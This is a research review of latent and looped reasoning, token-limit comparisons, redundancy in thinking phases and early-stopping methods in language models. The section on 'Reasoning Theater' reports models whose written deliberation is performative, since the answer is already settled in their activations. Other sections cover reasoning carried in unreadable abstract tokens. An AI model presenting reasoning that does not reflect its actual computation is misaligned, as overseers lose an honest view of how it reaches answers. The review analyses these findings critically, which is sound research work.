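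The models above were trained with a fixed number of loops. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which Raschka summarises, describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained with a random number of loops, so the user can choose the number later. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the model mostly stopped improving after about eight loops. On GSM8K's mathematical word problems and on programming tasks, it continued to improve with more. Written reasoning also helps more with mathematics than with common sense. The extra loops add computation, so these results do not show gains at equal computation.

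Looped models have a modest advantage over ordinary models that use similar resources. Raschka reports that *SMELT*, a September 2026 study, compared looped and ordinary models with about the same number of parameters, memory use and computation per token. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Most of the benefit of extra loops therefore seems to come from the added computation.

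### What is known about looping in GPT-6 Astra

The news magazine The Information reported, about two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Raschka wrote about the model shortly after its release. Raschka thinks it is highly likely, but attributes most of the model's quality to better training methods and data.

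OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, commented on depth, saying that the longest chain of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra could meet this limit by looping some of its layers or by having up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4, so his statement neither confirms nor rules out looping.

Astra has at most about twice GPT-4's depth per token, which limits how much looping could explain. On a problem that needs thousands of passes in sequence, this extra depth cannot replace a long thinking phase. It could still let the model combine several small steps before it writes, which might contribute to its strong direct answers.

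Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is also weak evidence that latent computation has replaced text. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar accuracy, and attributes this to Sol being more capable.

### Latent thoughts and the gap in larger models

Researchers can also train a model to replace its written steps with activations. The best-known early method is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. After each forward pass, Coconut feeds the final activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a token. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that Coconut's training replaces the written steps gradually and checks only the final answer.

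Each latent thought still takes its own forward pass, so Coconut keeps the step-by-step order of written reasoning. It can save time only if it uses fewer latent thoughts than written reasoning would use tokens. But a latent thought can hold much more information than a single word.

Later methods added more guidance during training. CODI trains one latent thought to match the activations of a model that reasons in writing, and SIM-CoT trains each latent thought so that a second model can recover the corresponding written step from it. On a small model, this was enough to match written reasoning. But Fan and colleagues report that no earlier latent method matched it on mathematics in models above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap widened as models got larger. They built LOTUS to close this gap. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

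| Base model | No steps | Written steps | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8% | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3% | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

As the models grew, the recovery fraction for CODI with SIM-CoT fell from 1.00 to 0.92 and then to 0.72. Its accuracy rose with size, but the accuracy of written reasoning rose faster. Fan and colleagues suggest that latent thoughts without a direct target can drift away from meaningful computation, which makes training unstable in larger models. Larger models may also start out better at written reasoning because they have learned from a lot of text with worked solutions, in which case a latent method would have to match a higher accuracy.

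The trend is based on three model sizes, and the largest is tiny by current standards. The trend is a reason not to assume that latent reasoning will work in a strong model because it worked in a small one, but it doesn't show that latent reasoning must fail at scale.

### A looped model that nearly closes the gap

LOTUS combines filler-like positions with loops. After the question, it adds 150 blank positions in six blocks of 25, one block for each expected step of the solution. The model processes all 150 at once and feeds the results back in, for six loops in total. During training, the final activations at each position have to predict the matching token of a written solution. After training, the model writes only the answer, without converting these activations into tokens.

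With the 3-billion-parameter model, LOTUS recovered 95% of the gain from written steps. Its accuracy was 70.0% with both of its main components, 63.3% without the targets from written solutions, and 49.7% with one blank position per step instead of 25.

The number of loops mattered even more. When Fan and colleagues ran the finished model with fewer loops than in training, accuracy fell to 55.0% with three and 22.7% with one. With a seventh loop, accuracy slipped to 69.3%. Users therefore can't handle harder problems by running this model for more loops, as they can by allowing a longer thinking phase. About 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, so the results provide little evidence about problems that need dozens.

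LOTUS saves time, but probably not computation. Its latent phase took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for short written equations. When the written steps were full sentences, the latent phase took 141 milliseconds and the written steps took 964, with almost the same accuracy (68.1% and 68.4%). LOTUS is faster because it processes many positions at once. Six loops over 150 positions make about 900 position updates, while a written solution in the short format would rarely have more than 150 tokens. By this count, LOTUS does at least six times as much computation on most problems.

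The latent phase also stays close to text. When the researchers translated the final activations into tokens, the correct token of the written solution was the top choice 70.9% of the time. To a large extent, the model had learned to put a written solution into its activations all at once. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) presents another method that refines a fixed set of latent positions together instead of producing them one by one.

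### Abstract tokens

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) uses a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which falls between reasoning in text and reasoning in activations. Before responding, the model writes up to 128 tokens from an invented 64-token vocabulary. Readers can't interpret these tokens, but unlike filler, they vary with the question. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so the model can build on earlier results.

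New tokens mean nothing to the model either at first, so it has to learn to use them.

1. The researchers give the model a question, a written solution, some abstract tokens and the answer. They stop the answer from attending to the written solution, so information from the solution can reach it only through the abstract tokens.
2. They remove the written solution. The model now produces abstract tokens from the question alone, and they train it to give the right answer after them. They go through both steps three times.
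3. They use reinforcement learning to reward the token sequences that lead to good responses, as judged by another language model.

The next table compares the result for Qwen3-8B with that of a version also trained with reinforcement learning, but on written reasoning. The token counts are averages and include the response.

| Benchmark | Written reasoning | Abstract tokens | Reduction in tokens |
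|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6%, 1,671 tokens | 90.8%, 144 tokens | 11.6 times |
| Graduate-level science | 51.5%, 1,382 tokens | 50.5%, 174 tokens | 7.9 times |
| Multi-step factual questions (score out of 100) | 58.1, 735 tokens | 58.8, 171 tokens | 4.3 times |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6%, 9,343 tokens | 24.4%, 3,438 tokens | 2.7 times |

On the first three benchmarks, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy with far fewer tokens. Each abstract token takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, so the model also used much less computation.

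On the hard AIME problems, by contrast, the model evidently still used a lot of visible reasoning, and the abstract tokens replaced only part of the written chain. The model can write at most 128 abstract tokens, so at least 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens were ordinary text in the response.

The MATH-500 result needs some caution too. Ramji and colleagues also trained a version of the model with 128 identical pause tokens, a form of filler, before each response. Its output averaged 142 tokens including the pause tokens, which leaves about 14 for the response, too few for most written solutions. Yet it solved 78.6% of the problems, compared with 13% to 33% for He and Fan's models with filler. Further training may explain some of the difference, but the difference is surprisingly large. If the 78.6% is right, most of these problems needed no written steps after training. Compared with pause tokens,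 abstract tokens added about 12 points and full written reasoning added 14.

The order of the abstract tokens seems to carry information. When the researchers shuffled them, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. By the definitions used here, the tokens are still written reasoning, though very compact and unreadable. The model has shortened its text rather than moved all the work into its activations.

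### Retrained models and existing ones

All of these experiments, except the filler tests on ordinary models, trained a model to use the method being tested. LOTUS shows that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model can learn to solve school-level word problems in its activations nearly as well as in writing. It does not show that the original model had both abilities and could switch between them. The versions with no steps, written steps and latent steps were trained separately, so their recovery fractions compare three sets of weights.

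The models in these studies could leave out written steps when answering, but they had first learned from steps written by someone else. LOTUS uses the tokens of written solutions as training targets, Abstract Chain-of-Thought passes the solutions through its new vocabulary, and the small models of Pfau and colleagues learned to use dots only with the help of written examples.

A more direct sign of substitution would be a model that writes less, without being prompted to, when it has more latent computation. Raschka describes an experiment, *Full-bandwidth transformer* (August 2026), that passed each token's final activations to the next token along with the text. In a 1-billion-parameter base model, this shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The effect disappeared after instruction tuning, and the researchers did not check whether adding ordinary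 layers would also have shortened the text.

A model with an adjustable number of loops would allow a better test, because researchers could apply the overlap formula to the same weights with few or many loops, with and without written steps.

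## Comparing conditions under equal token limits

A model usually writes far more with its thinking phase on than with it off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which R1-Distill-32B wrote 6,099 tokens on a competition problem with thinking and 373 without. If the longer responses are more accurate, the reason could be the thinking phase or the extra writing. Giving both conditions the same token limit may not settle which, because a limit that leaves plenty of room for a short solution may cut off a long one before it reaches the answer. The comparison then mostly measures how often responses are cut off.

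### How a limit lowers accuracy

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, split the accuracy of a limited thinking phase into two parts:

accuracy = (share finished × accuracy when finished) + (share cut off × accuracy when cut off)

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its responses within the token limit and gets 95% of those right. It gets 10% of the cut-off responses right, because some already contain the answer.

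0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 10% = 57% + 4% = 61%

With thinking off, the same model writes short solutions that all fit within the limit, and 85% of them are right. Accuracy is 24 percentage points lower with thinking on, even though the model is usually right when it finishes.

By the same formula, thinking would catch up if 88% of responses finished and the other two accuracies stayed the same, since (85 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10) is about 0.88.

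In practice, those accuracies change with the limit. Models tend to write more on harder problems, so the responses that finish are mostly on easier ones. The 95% therefore does not estimate what the model would score with unlimited tokens, and it cannot be compared directly with the 85%, which covers every problem. A researcher can compare the two conditions on only the problems where thinking finished, or raise the limit until nearly all responses finish.

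Accuracy on cut-off responses also depends on how the researcher scores them. The strictest rule is to count them all as wrong. A more lenient rule is to take the last number in the text as the answer. A third method, budget forcing, closes the thinking block at the limit and makes the model answer immediately.

Equal token limits can distort a comparison even when thinking is on in both conditions. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared two training methods under a limit of 2,048 tokens. On one benchmark, the limit cut off 41.9% of responses from models trained with one method and 35.5% from models trained with the other. The paper treats this comparison as descriptive only, because the results reflect both answer quality and the truncation rate.

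### NoThinking still writes a solution

Ma and colleagues tested whether reasoning models need their thinking phase by filling the thinking block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then wrote its answer after the closed block. They call this NoThinking, but the model still writes out its steps. In the 373-token example, it states a rule for logarithms, applies it to both equations and derives the result. The experiment therefore compares long written reasoning with short written reasoning, and doesn't show what the model could compute in its activations without writing steps.

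On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking scored 28.9% at about 700 tokens. NoThinking generally did better below about 3,000 tokens, but thinking was ahead at around 3,500 when each method had one attempt. On programming problems, thinking led even at low limits. NoThinking did not shorten those responses much, so it had less of an advantage.

The matching favoured NoThinking in one respect. Ma and colleagues measured NoThinking's average length, then gave thinking a hard limit slightly below it. A method that averages 700 tokens can use 300 on an easy problem and 1,500 on a hard one, while a method limited to 700 can never use more. The smallest limits they list for AMC 2023 are 1,600 tokens for NoThinking and 700 for thinking, so the two conditions probably had similar averages but very different limits.

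The researchers also compared the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. On AIME 2025, with a limit of 3,500 tokens per attempt, that chance was 53.7% for NoThinking and 40.0% for thinking. But a user without the answer key has to pick one attempt. When the researchers chose by a vote weighted by the model's confidence, NoThinking scored 33.3% and thinking scored 30.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

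The evidence for NoThinking is stronger where software can check every attempt, as in formal theorem proving. On the MiniF2F benchmark, several NoThinking attempts per problem solved 36.4% of problems and used about 190,000 tokens in total. Single attempts with full thinking solved 34.8% and used about 744,000. The shorter solutions were evidently a good substitute on this benchmark, though both methods failed on most problems.

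*AdaptThink* (2025) used an empty thinking block instead of the dummy sentence and found that thinking helped notably only on hard problems. This agrees with the results at higher limits, since a short solution is most likely to be inadequate when the problem is hard.

### Where the ranking reverses

Nie and colleagues measured accuracy at several token limits, which is more informative than measuring it at only one. They used Qwen3-8B and two models from the later Qwen3.5 family. Each limit covered the thinking phase and the answer together.

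| Problems | Model | Token limit | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 2,048 | About 93% | About 93% |
| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% |
| Five BIG-Bench Hard tasks | Qwen3-8B | 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 2,048 | 68.4% | 54.8% |
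| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 68.6% | 71.0% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3.5-27B | 512 | 95.5% | 18.4% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3.5-27B | 4,096 | 98.0% | 87.5% |

On GSM8K, thinking mode matches non-thinking mode at a limit of 2,048 tokens, but uses an average of 744 tokens compared with 153. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which test logic and common sense, thinking overtakes non-thinking between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. On MATH-500 it does so between 2,048 and 4,096, although its lead of 2.4 points on 500 problems is well within the margin of error. With the 27-billion-parameter model, thinking is still behind at 4,096 tokens.

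Truncation explains most of these gaps. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its thinking responses. It got 99.0% of those right and 31.8% of the unfinished ones, for a total accuracy of 56.9%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the scoring rule, and fell below 6% without rules for recovering unmarked answers. Since 37.4% of responses finished and nearly all of those were correct, the stricter scoring must have rejected many complete, correct answers as well.

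The formula always fits when researchers measure all its parts at the same token limit. It makes a real prediction only when they apply it to a different limit, and those predictions have had mixed results. Accuracies measured at 512 tokens predicted the BIG-Bench Hard score at 2,048 tokens to within 0.8 points. On MATH-500, a prediction from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens was off by about 12 points because accuracy on cut-off responses rose from 17.8% to 36.5%.

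Nie and colleagues conclude that thinking's disadvantage grows with model size, but their data fit a difference between model families better. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, thinking trailed by 36 points for Qwen3-8B, 78 for Qwen3.5-9B and 77 for Qwen3.5-27B, so tripling the size within the Qwen3.5 family made almost no difference. For Qwen3-32B, which they tested on 120 problems, the gap was 38 points, about the same as for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The gap is probably larger for the Qwen3.5 models because they write longer thinking phases.

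Even with thinking off, Qwen3-8B needs room to write out its solutions. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, it scored 12.0% with a limit of 64 tokens, 54.5% with 128 and 89.0% with 256. If it had been answering directly, 64 tokens would have been more than enough. Its responses average about 150 tokens and evidently contain steps that it needs, so comparing thinking on with thinking off is also a comparison of two kinds of written reasoning.

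One of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks is a three-object version of the cup problem. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 88.8% with thinking off and 0.8% with it on. At 2,048 tokens, the scores were 94.8% and 99.2%. The model had run out of tokens at the lower limit, so a study that used only that limit could have wrongly concluded that thinking ruins the model's ability to track objects.

### Unfinished reasoning or a missing answer?

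A token limit can lower accuracy because the model has not yet worked out the answer, has worked it out but not written it, or is misled by its own unfinished text. Su and colleagues favour the last explanation in *Broken Chains*, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% with no reasoning and 17% with reasoning limited to half its usual length. At 30% of the usual length, the scores were 47% and 7%.

These results are hard to interpret because each condition's limit was based on its own usual length, so the token limits were not equal. If a model normally wrote 10,000 tokens with reasoning and 200 without, the half-length limits would be 5,000 and 100. The condition with reasoning may therefore have performed worse despite having many more tokens.

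The "no reasoning" condition is also doubtful because Su and colleagues used a system prompt to suppress reasoning, which is a weak control. With token limits, the model scored 53% on AIME problems in this condition, which would be remarkable for this model if its answers were truly direct. Without token limits, it scored no more than 10% in the same condition on HMMT, another hard competition. The model may have remembered some published AIME answers, but it may also have written out steps.

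The scores at different limits support the same conclusion. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits. If the responses had contained only that number, limiting them to 30% of their usual length should have made most of them wrong. The model still scored 47%, so its responses probably contained other text that it could do without.

The sample also looks small. Su and colleagues do not state its size, but all four scores are consistent with 30 problems, the number in one year's AIME. If there were 30, the main comparison would be 16 correct answers against 5. Treating the conditions as separate samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 59 percentage points for the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

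The effect also does not hold for every model. Grok 4.1 scored 83% with its reasoning limited to a tenth of the usual length, and 97% with it limited to 70% of that length. It may be better than other models at shortening its reasoning, or the limit may not have covered all its hidden text. The study does not report the share of responses that each model finished, which would help explain the difference.

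Budget forcing, which makes a model answer when it reaches the token limit, can distinguish responses that lack only a final answer from those whose reasoning is unfinished. *Budget Internalization* applied it to Qwen3.5-4B at a limit of 4,000 tokens, where the model ran out of tokens on nearly every problem. Forcing an answer raised accuracy by 56.2 points on graduate-level science questions. Random guesses among four options would have added about 24 points, so the model had often done enough work to answer without giving one. On AIME, forcing an answer added only 8.9 points, so most of the cut-off reasoning was probably still far from a solution.

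Nie and colleagues found that a cut-off thinking phase can contain more useful information than the model's own continuation shows. On 106 MATH-500 problems where the model had used up 1,024 thinking tokens, scoring the cut-off text directly gave 10.4%. The same model scored 35.8% when it read that text with thinking off and had a separate token allowance for its answer. The size of this gain suggests that the unfinished reasoning did not mainly mislead the model.

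Truncated thinking can still give lower accuracy than no thinking. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 67.6% when its thinking was cut off at 256 tokens, and 87.0% when it wrote a short solution without thinking first. In the cut-off condition, the thinking and answer together averaged 263 tokens, about 8 more than the thinking alone. The model apparently gave a number immediately instead of working through the rest of the problem.

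### How a limit distorts the overlap

A shared token limit is especially harmful to the four-condition experiment. The condition with both a thinking phase and visible reasoning usually needs the most tokens, so it loses the most responses to the limit. This makes the two kinds of reasoning look more redundant than they are.

Suppose that, in the original invented example, a token limit cuts off 10% of responses in the thinking condition and 20% in the condition with both, regardless of difficulty, and that every cut-off response counts as wrong.

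| Measure | No limit | Shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% |
| Thinking phase only | 80% | 72% |
| Visible reasoning only | 70% | 70% |
| Both | 84% | 67.2% |
| Overlap | 26 points | 34.8 points |
| Overlap ratio | 0.87 | 1.16 |

The ratio is above 1 here because the model ran out of tokens, so it isn't evidence that the two kinds of reasoning interfere with each other. Token limits might also explain why Grok 4.1 did worse with code and comments together than with either alone in *Broken Chains*, since those scores also came from limited responses.

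### Models trained under a fixed limit

Token limits during training also affect the comparison. *Budget Internalization* trained small models with reinforcement learning and gave no reward for responses that reached the limit without an answer. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's results on AIME problems before this training and after one run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Test limit | Original model: cut off | Original model: accuracy | Trained model: accuracy |
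|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 67% | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 33% | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 7% | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Up to 32,000 tokens, the original model's accuracy is close to the share of responses it finishes. The trained model learned to finish early and is far better at low limits, but it stops improving at 16,000 tokens and the original model overtakes it. The effect was larger with a training limit of 4,000 tokens. Averaged over three runs, the trained models were 34.8 points ahead of the original at 4,000 tokens and 30.2 points behind at 64,000.

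Making a trained model write more did not restore the lost ability. The researchers removed its final answer, added the word "Wait" and had it continue, up to four times. This did not improve its accuracy on AIME at the highest token limit.

The cause seems to be training on cut-off reasoning rather than on short reasoning. In a separate test, the researchers trained the original model on its own correct solutions of up to about 4,000 tokens. At the highest limit, the model trained on solutions that had ended naturally scored 4.3 points above the original, while the one trained on longer solutions that had been cut short and forced to an answer scored 38.4 points below it. These models have only 4 to 5 billion active parameters and most of the tests were in mathematics, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in frontier models.

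### One long attempt or several short ones

A model can use extra tokens to think for longer, or to solve the problem several times and combine the results. Comparing the two at the same total length is an important control, because one long thinking phase should do better if its advantage comes from building on earlier steps.

Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, compared these approaches on two years of AIME problems. Each method in the table has a nominal total of 24,000 thinking tokens.

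| Method | Qwen3-8B, 2024 | Qwen3-8B, 2025 | Qwen3-4B, 2024 | Qwen3-4B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long attempt | 66.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 63.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Three attempts, then a summary | 80.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

In the summary method, the model reads its three attempts and writes a final answer. This method beat the single long attempt in three of these four comparisons and tied in the fourth. With a third model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the two methods tied on both sets. Majority voting had no consistent advantage.

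Each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Qwen3-8B's single attempt scored two problems higher with 20,000 tokens than with 24,000, which is probably noise. The token totals are not exactly equal either, because Iacobacci and colleagues set a minimum length for each thinking phase, adding "Wait" when the model stopped too soon, but no maximum. Models may have exceeded the minimum by different amounts in different conditions. A model forced past its natural stopping point may also reason worse than one that continues unprompted.

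The MATH-500 results from Nie and colleagues compare actual token use more cleanly. One thinking response with a limit of 4,096 tokens used an average of 2,567 and scored 71.0%. A vote among five responses with thinking off used 2,685 and scored 76.6%. This shows that several short solutions can replace one long one, but it does not show that the model could do without writing, because those five responses also contained written steps.

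A related method has the model answer again after seeing its previous answer. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared this with independent attempts in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* and found that the independent attempts did better in mathematics and programming. They ruled out longer input as the main cause, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. The successive answers were more alike than the independent ones, and the model thought for much less time when it could see an earlier solution.

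Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, so the successive attempts probably used fewer tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) matched computation and found the opposite result, with successive attempts beating independent ones. It also gave more weight to answers in which the model was more confident, while independent attempts typically went to a simple majority vote. The disagreement could therefore come from the matching, the voting rule or both. Neither study compares successive attempts with one uninterrupted thinking phase, in which the model can change direction before committing to an answer.

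### What to hold equal

The right way to match two conditions depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| What is equal | Question it answers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | Which works better when no response may exceed this length? | Cuts off long reasoning |
| Average tokens used | Which gets more accuracy from the same amount of writing? | One condition may save tokens on easy problems for use on hard ones |
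| Price | Which is more accurate for the same money? | Depends on the provider's current prices |
| Time | Which is more accurate when the user waits equally long? | Depends on hardware and on running attempts in parallel |
| Total computation | Does it matter how the computation is organised? | Outsiders often cannot measure it on closed models |

Two conditions with equal token counts can still differ in running time, price and computation. For example, five attempts of 1,000 tokens each produce as many written tokens as one attempt of 5,000, but if the five run at the same time, they finish in about a fifth of the time. They may cost more if the provider charges for the prompt five times. The long attempt takes somewhat more computation per token towards the end, because the model has more earlier text to attend to.

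Text that the model rereads also counts toward the token total. In one method that Nie and colleagues tested, the model first tries to write a short solution. If it runs out of room, it switches to a thinking phase, and if the limit cuts that off too, it rereads the unfinished reasoning in a separate pass and answers. This method scored 78.8% on MATH-500 and wrote an average of 2,645 tokens. Rereading added 1,286, for a total of 3,931. Reading a token is usually faster than writing one because the model can read many at once, but it still takes computation.

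Average tokens used is a good basis for comparing the thinking phase with visible reasoning, because both are ordinary text from the same model. It is best to measure accuracy at several lengths and compare the curves. *HyperThink* (2026) uses three helpful reference conditions: thinking with no special limit, thinking stopped at a set length with a forced answer, and the model's ordinary non-thinking mode. The first shows what the model can achieve, and the second reduces the number of missing answers. Researchers should also report how many responses finished and how accurate the finished ones were.

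Token counts are a poor basis for comparing written reasoning with latent computation, because loops and filler tokens add computation without adding written steps. Experiments that use loops or filler can show whether the written steps themselves help only if all conditions use the same total computation. Giving each condition equal time is a separate test, because a model can process filler much faster than it can write a solution.

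## Finding out how much written reasoning was needed and what omitting it saves

Token limits show how well a model does with less room to write. Researchers can find out how much of its normal writing the model needed by cutting off a finished thinking phase at different points and making the model answer from what remains. Often the model could have answered much sooner. Using this to shorten reasoning in normal use is harder, because nobody has the correct answer to check when the model can safely stop.

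### How much of a finished thinking phase was redundant

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, split each thinking phase into steps, mostly at paragraph breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Therefore". They gave the model only its first step, closed the thinking block and asked for the final answer. Then they tried the first two steps, the first three and so on. If the model first gets the right answer after k of its N steps,

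redundancy = 1 − k ÷ N

A thinking phase of 50 steps has a redundancy of 80% if the first ten are enough.

The researchers ran four reasoning models three times on each of 60 GSM8K and 150 MATH-500 problems and analysed the 1,880 attempts that ended in a correct answer. As a check, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model without a thinking phase, also answered from the same shortened texts.

| Model | Problems | Average steps | Redundancy when the model itself answers | Redundancy when GPT-4o-mini answers |
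|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

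In six of the eight rows, the first step was enough in at least half of the attempts when the models produced their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on one problem about the domain of a logarithm, although the first step contained the solution. It needed all 45 steps on a base-conversion problem. Redundancy was lower on harder problems. For R1-Distill-7B, it fell from 73.1% on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 46.1% on the hardest.

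These percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the definition requires at least one step of reasoning. When the first step was enough, the model may have used it or may have been able to answer without it. Models can also keep reasoning after the thinking block is closed, as QwQ-32B did in tests by Koh and colleagues. If that happened here, the measure would count the deleted steps as unnecessary even though the model wrote replacements for them.

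The definition also uses the first correct answer, even if the model would get the problem wrong again one step later. Suppose a model has an independent 20% chance of answering correctly at each of the first five steps. It will be right at least once in 67% of cases, although stopping at any one of those steps would give a correct answer only 20% of the time.

In another test, the researchers deleted one step at a time. On MATH-500, this changed the answer in only 0.9% of cases. This doesn't show that 99% of the steps could be deleted at once, because when two steps state the same result, the model can do without either one but may still need the other.

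### Does the reward cause it?

Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to training that rewards a correct answer regardless of its length. In their mathematical model, each attempt to make progress succeeds with probability p, and a correct answer requires K successes. They prove that, under such a reward, no strategy with finite expected length is optimal.

The proof works only if the model can't detect when it has made enough progress. If it can, it could stop after its Kth success and always be right, so endless thinking is not the only optimal strategy. It would need K ÷ p attempts on average, or six if K is 3 and p is 0.5.

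The reward is still a plausible cause of long thinking phases, because it does not penalize unnecessary text. Zhai and colleagues recommend subtracting a small length penalty from the reward during training, or setting a token budget based on the problem's difficulty.

### Why an early answer may still need checking

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) measured when five models first reached the answer they would eventually give. Between 41% and 52% of their reasoning tokens came after that point. Much of this text repeats or checks earlier work, and some of the checks may be useful.

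Suppose a model has the right answer to 80 of 100 questions halfway through its thinking. In the second half it corrects 12 wrong answers and changes 2 right ones to wrong ones, so it finishes with 90. Stopping every response halfway would lose 10 correct answers overall, even though the second half seems unnecessary for the 78 questions the model had right throughout. A study of only the questions where the early answer was right would not detect this loss.

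Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations, made the model answer early, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed a choice. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance accuracy and improved as the model wrote. This contrast was much clearer in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when the model appears to deliberate although its activations already contain a confident answer.

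On one MMLU question, stopping the reasoning when the probe reached 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer. The question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted from DeepSeek-R1's activations the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38, the model distinguished between the two versions and changed its answer.

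Corrections of this kind seem to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These responses contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step as the others. The researchers did not find a consistent link between the exact moment of a correction and a change in the activations.

They also used the probe to decide when to stop DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. If the original accuracy were 90%, that would be a loss of 2.7 points. The probe chose among four options, so these savings may not carry over to open-ended answers.

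### How well stopping rules work

Some simple stopping rules greatly reduce accuracy. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often repeats an intermediate result before it finishes the calculation.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten more sophisticated early-stopping methods on five open models and eight benchmarks. They recorded each model's full thinking phase once, then replayed it to see where each method would have stopped it. Their token counts included the short trial answers that some methods use to decide when to stop. The table gives average accuracy in mathematics and science.

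| Method | How it decides | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | – | 38.1% | 51.3% |
| Full thinking | – | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| DEER | Confidence in short continuations | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| PUMA | Trial answers and the preceding reasoning | 79.9% | 78.4% |
| TERMINATOR | A trained predictor that reads activations | 45.0% | 63.3% |
| Hindsight choice | The shortest tested length that gives the right answer | 89.4% | 89.1% |

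The hindsight choice scores higher than full thinking because it keeps correct answers that the model later replaces with wrong ones. It also gets several chances at each question, so its score overstates what a real method could achieve. On a yes/no question, five independent guesses would include a right answer 97% of the time. The gap between the real methods and the hindsight choice is therefore an upper estimate of what better stopping could gain.

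Most of the methods failed mainly by stopping too early. Statistical Early Exit, which uses measures of uncertainty, kept the full accuracy of gpt-oss-20b but saved very few tokens. It scored 0.19 on a measure that combines accuracy and token use, while DEER scored 0.38 despite being 5 points less accurate. The methods did worse on programming and on questions that test for false statements. On the false-statement questions, DEER reduced Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy to 46.5%, below the 52.4% it achieved without thinking.

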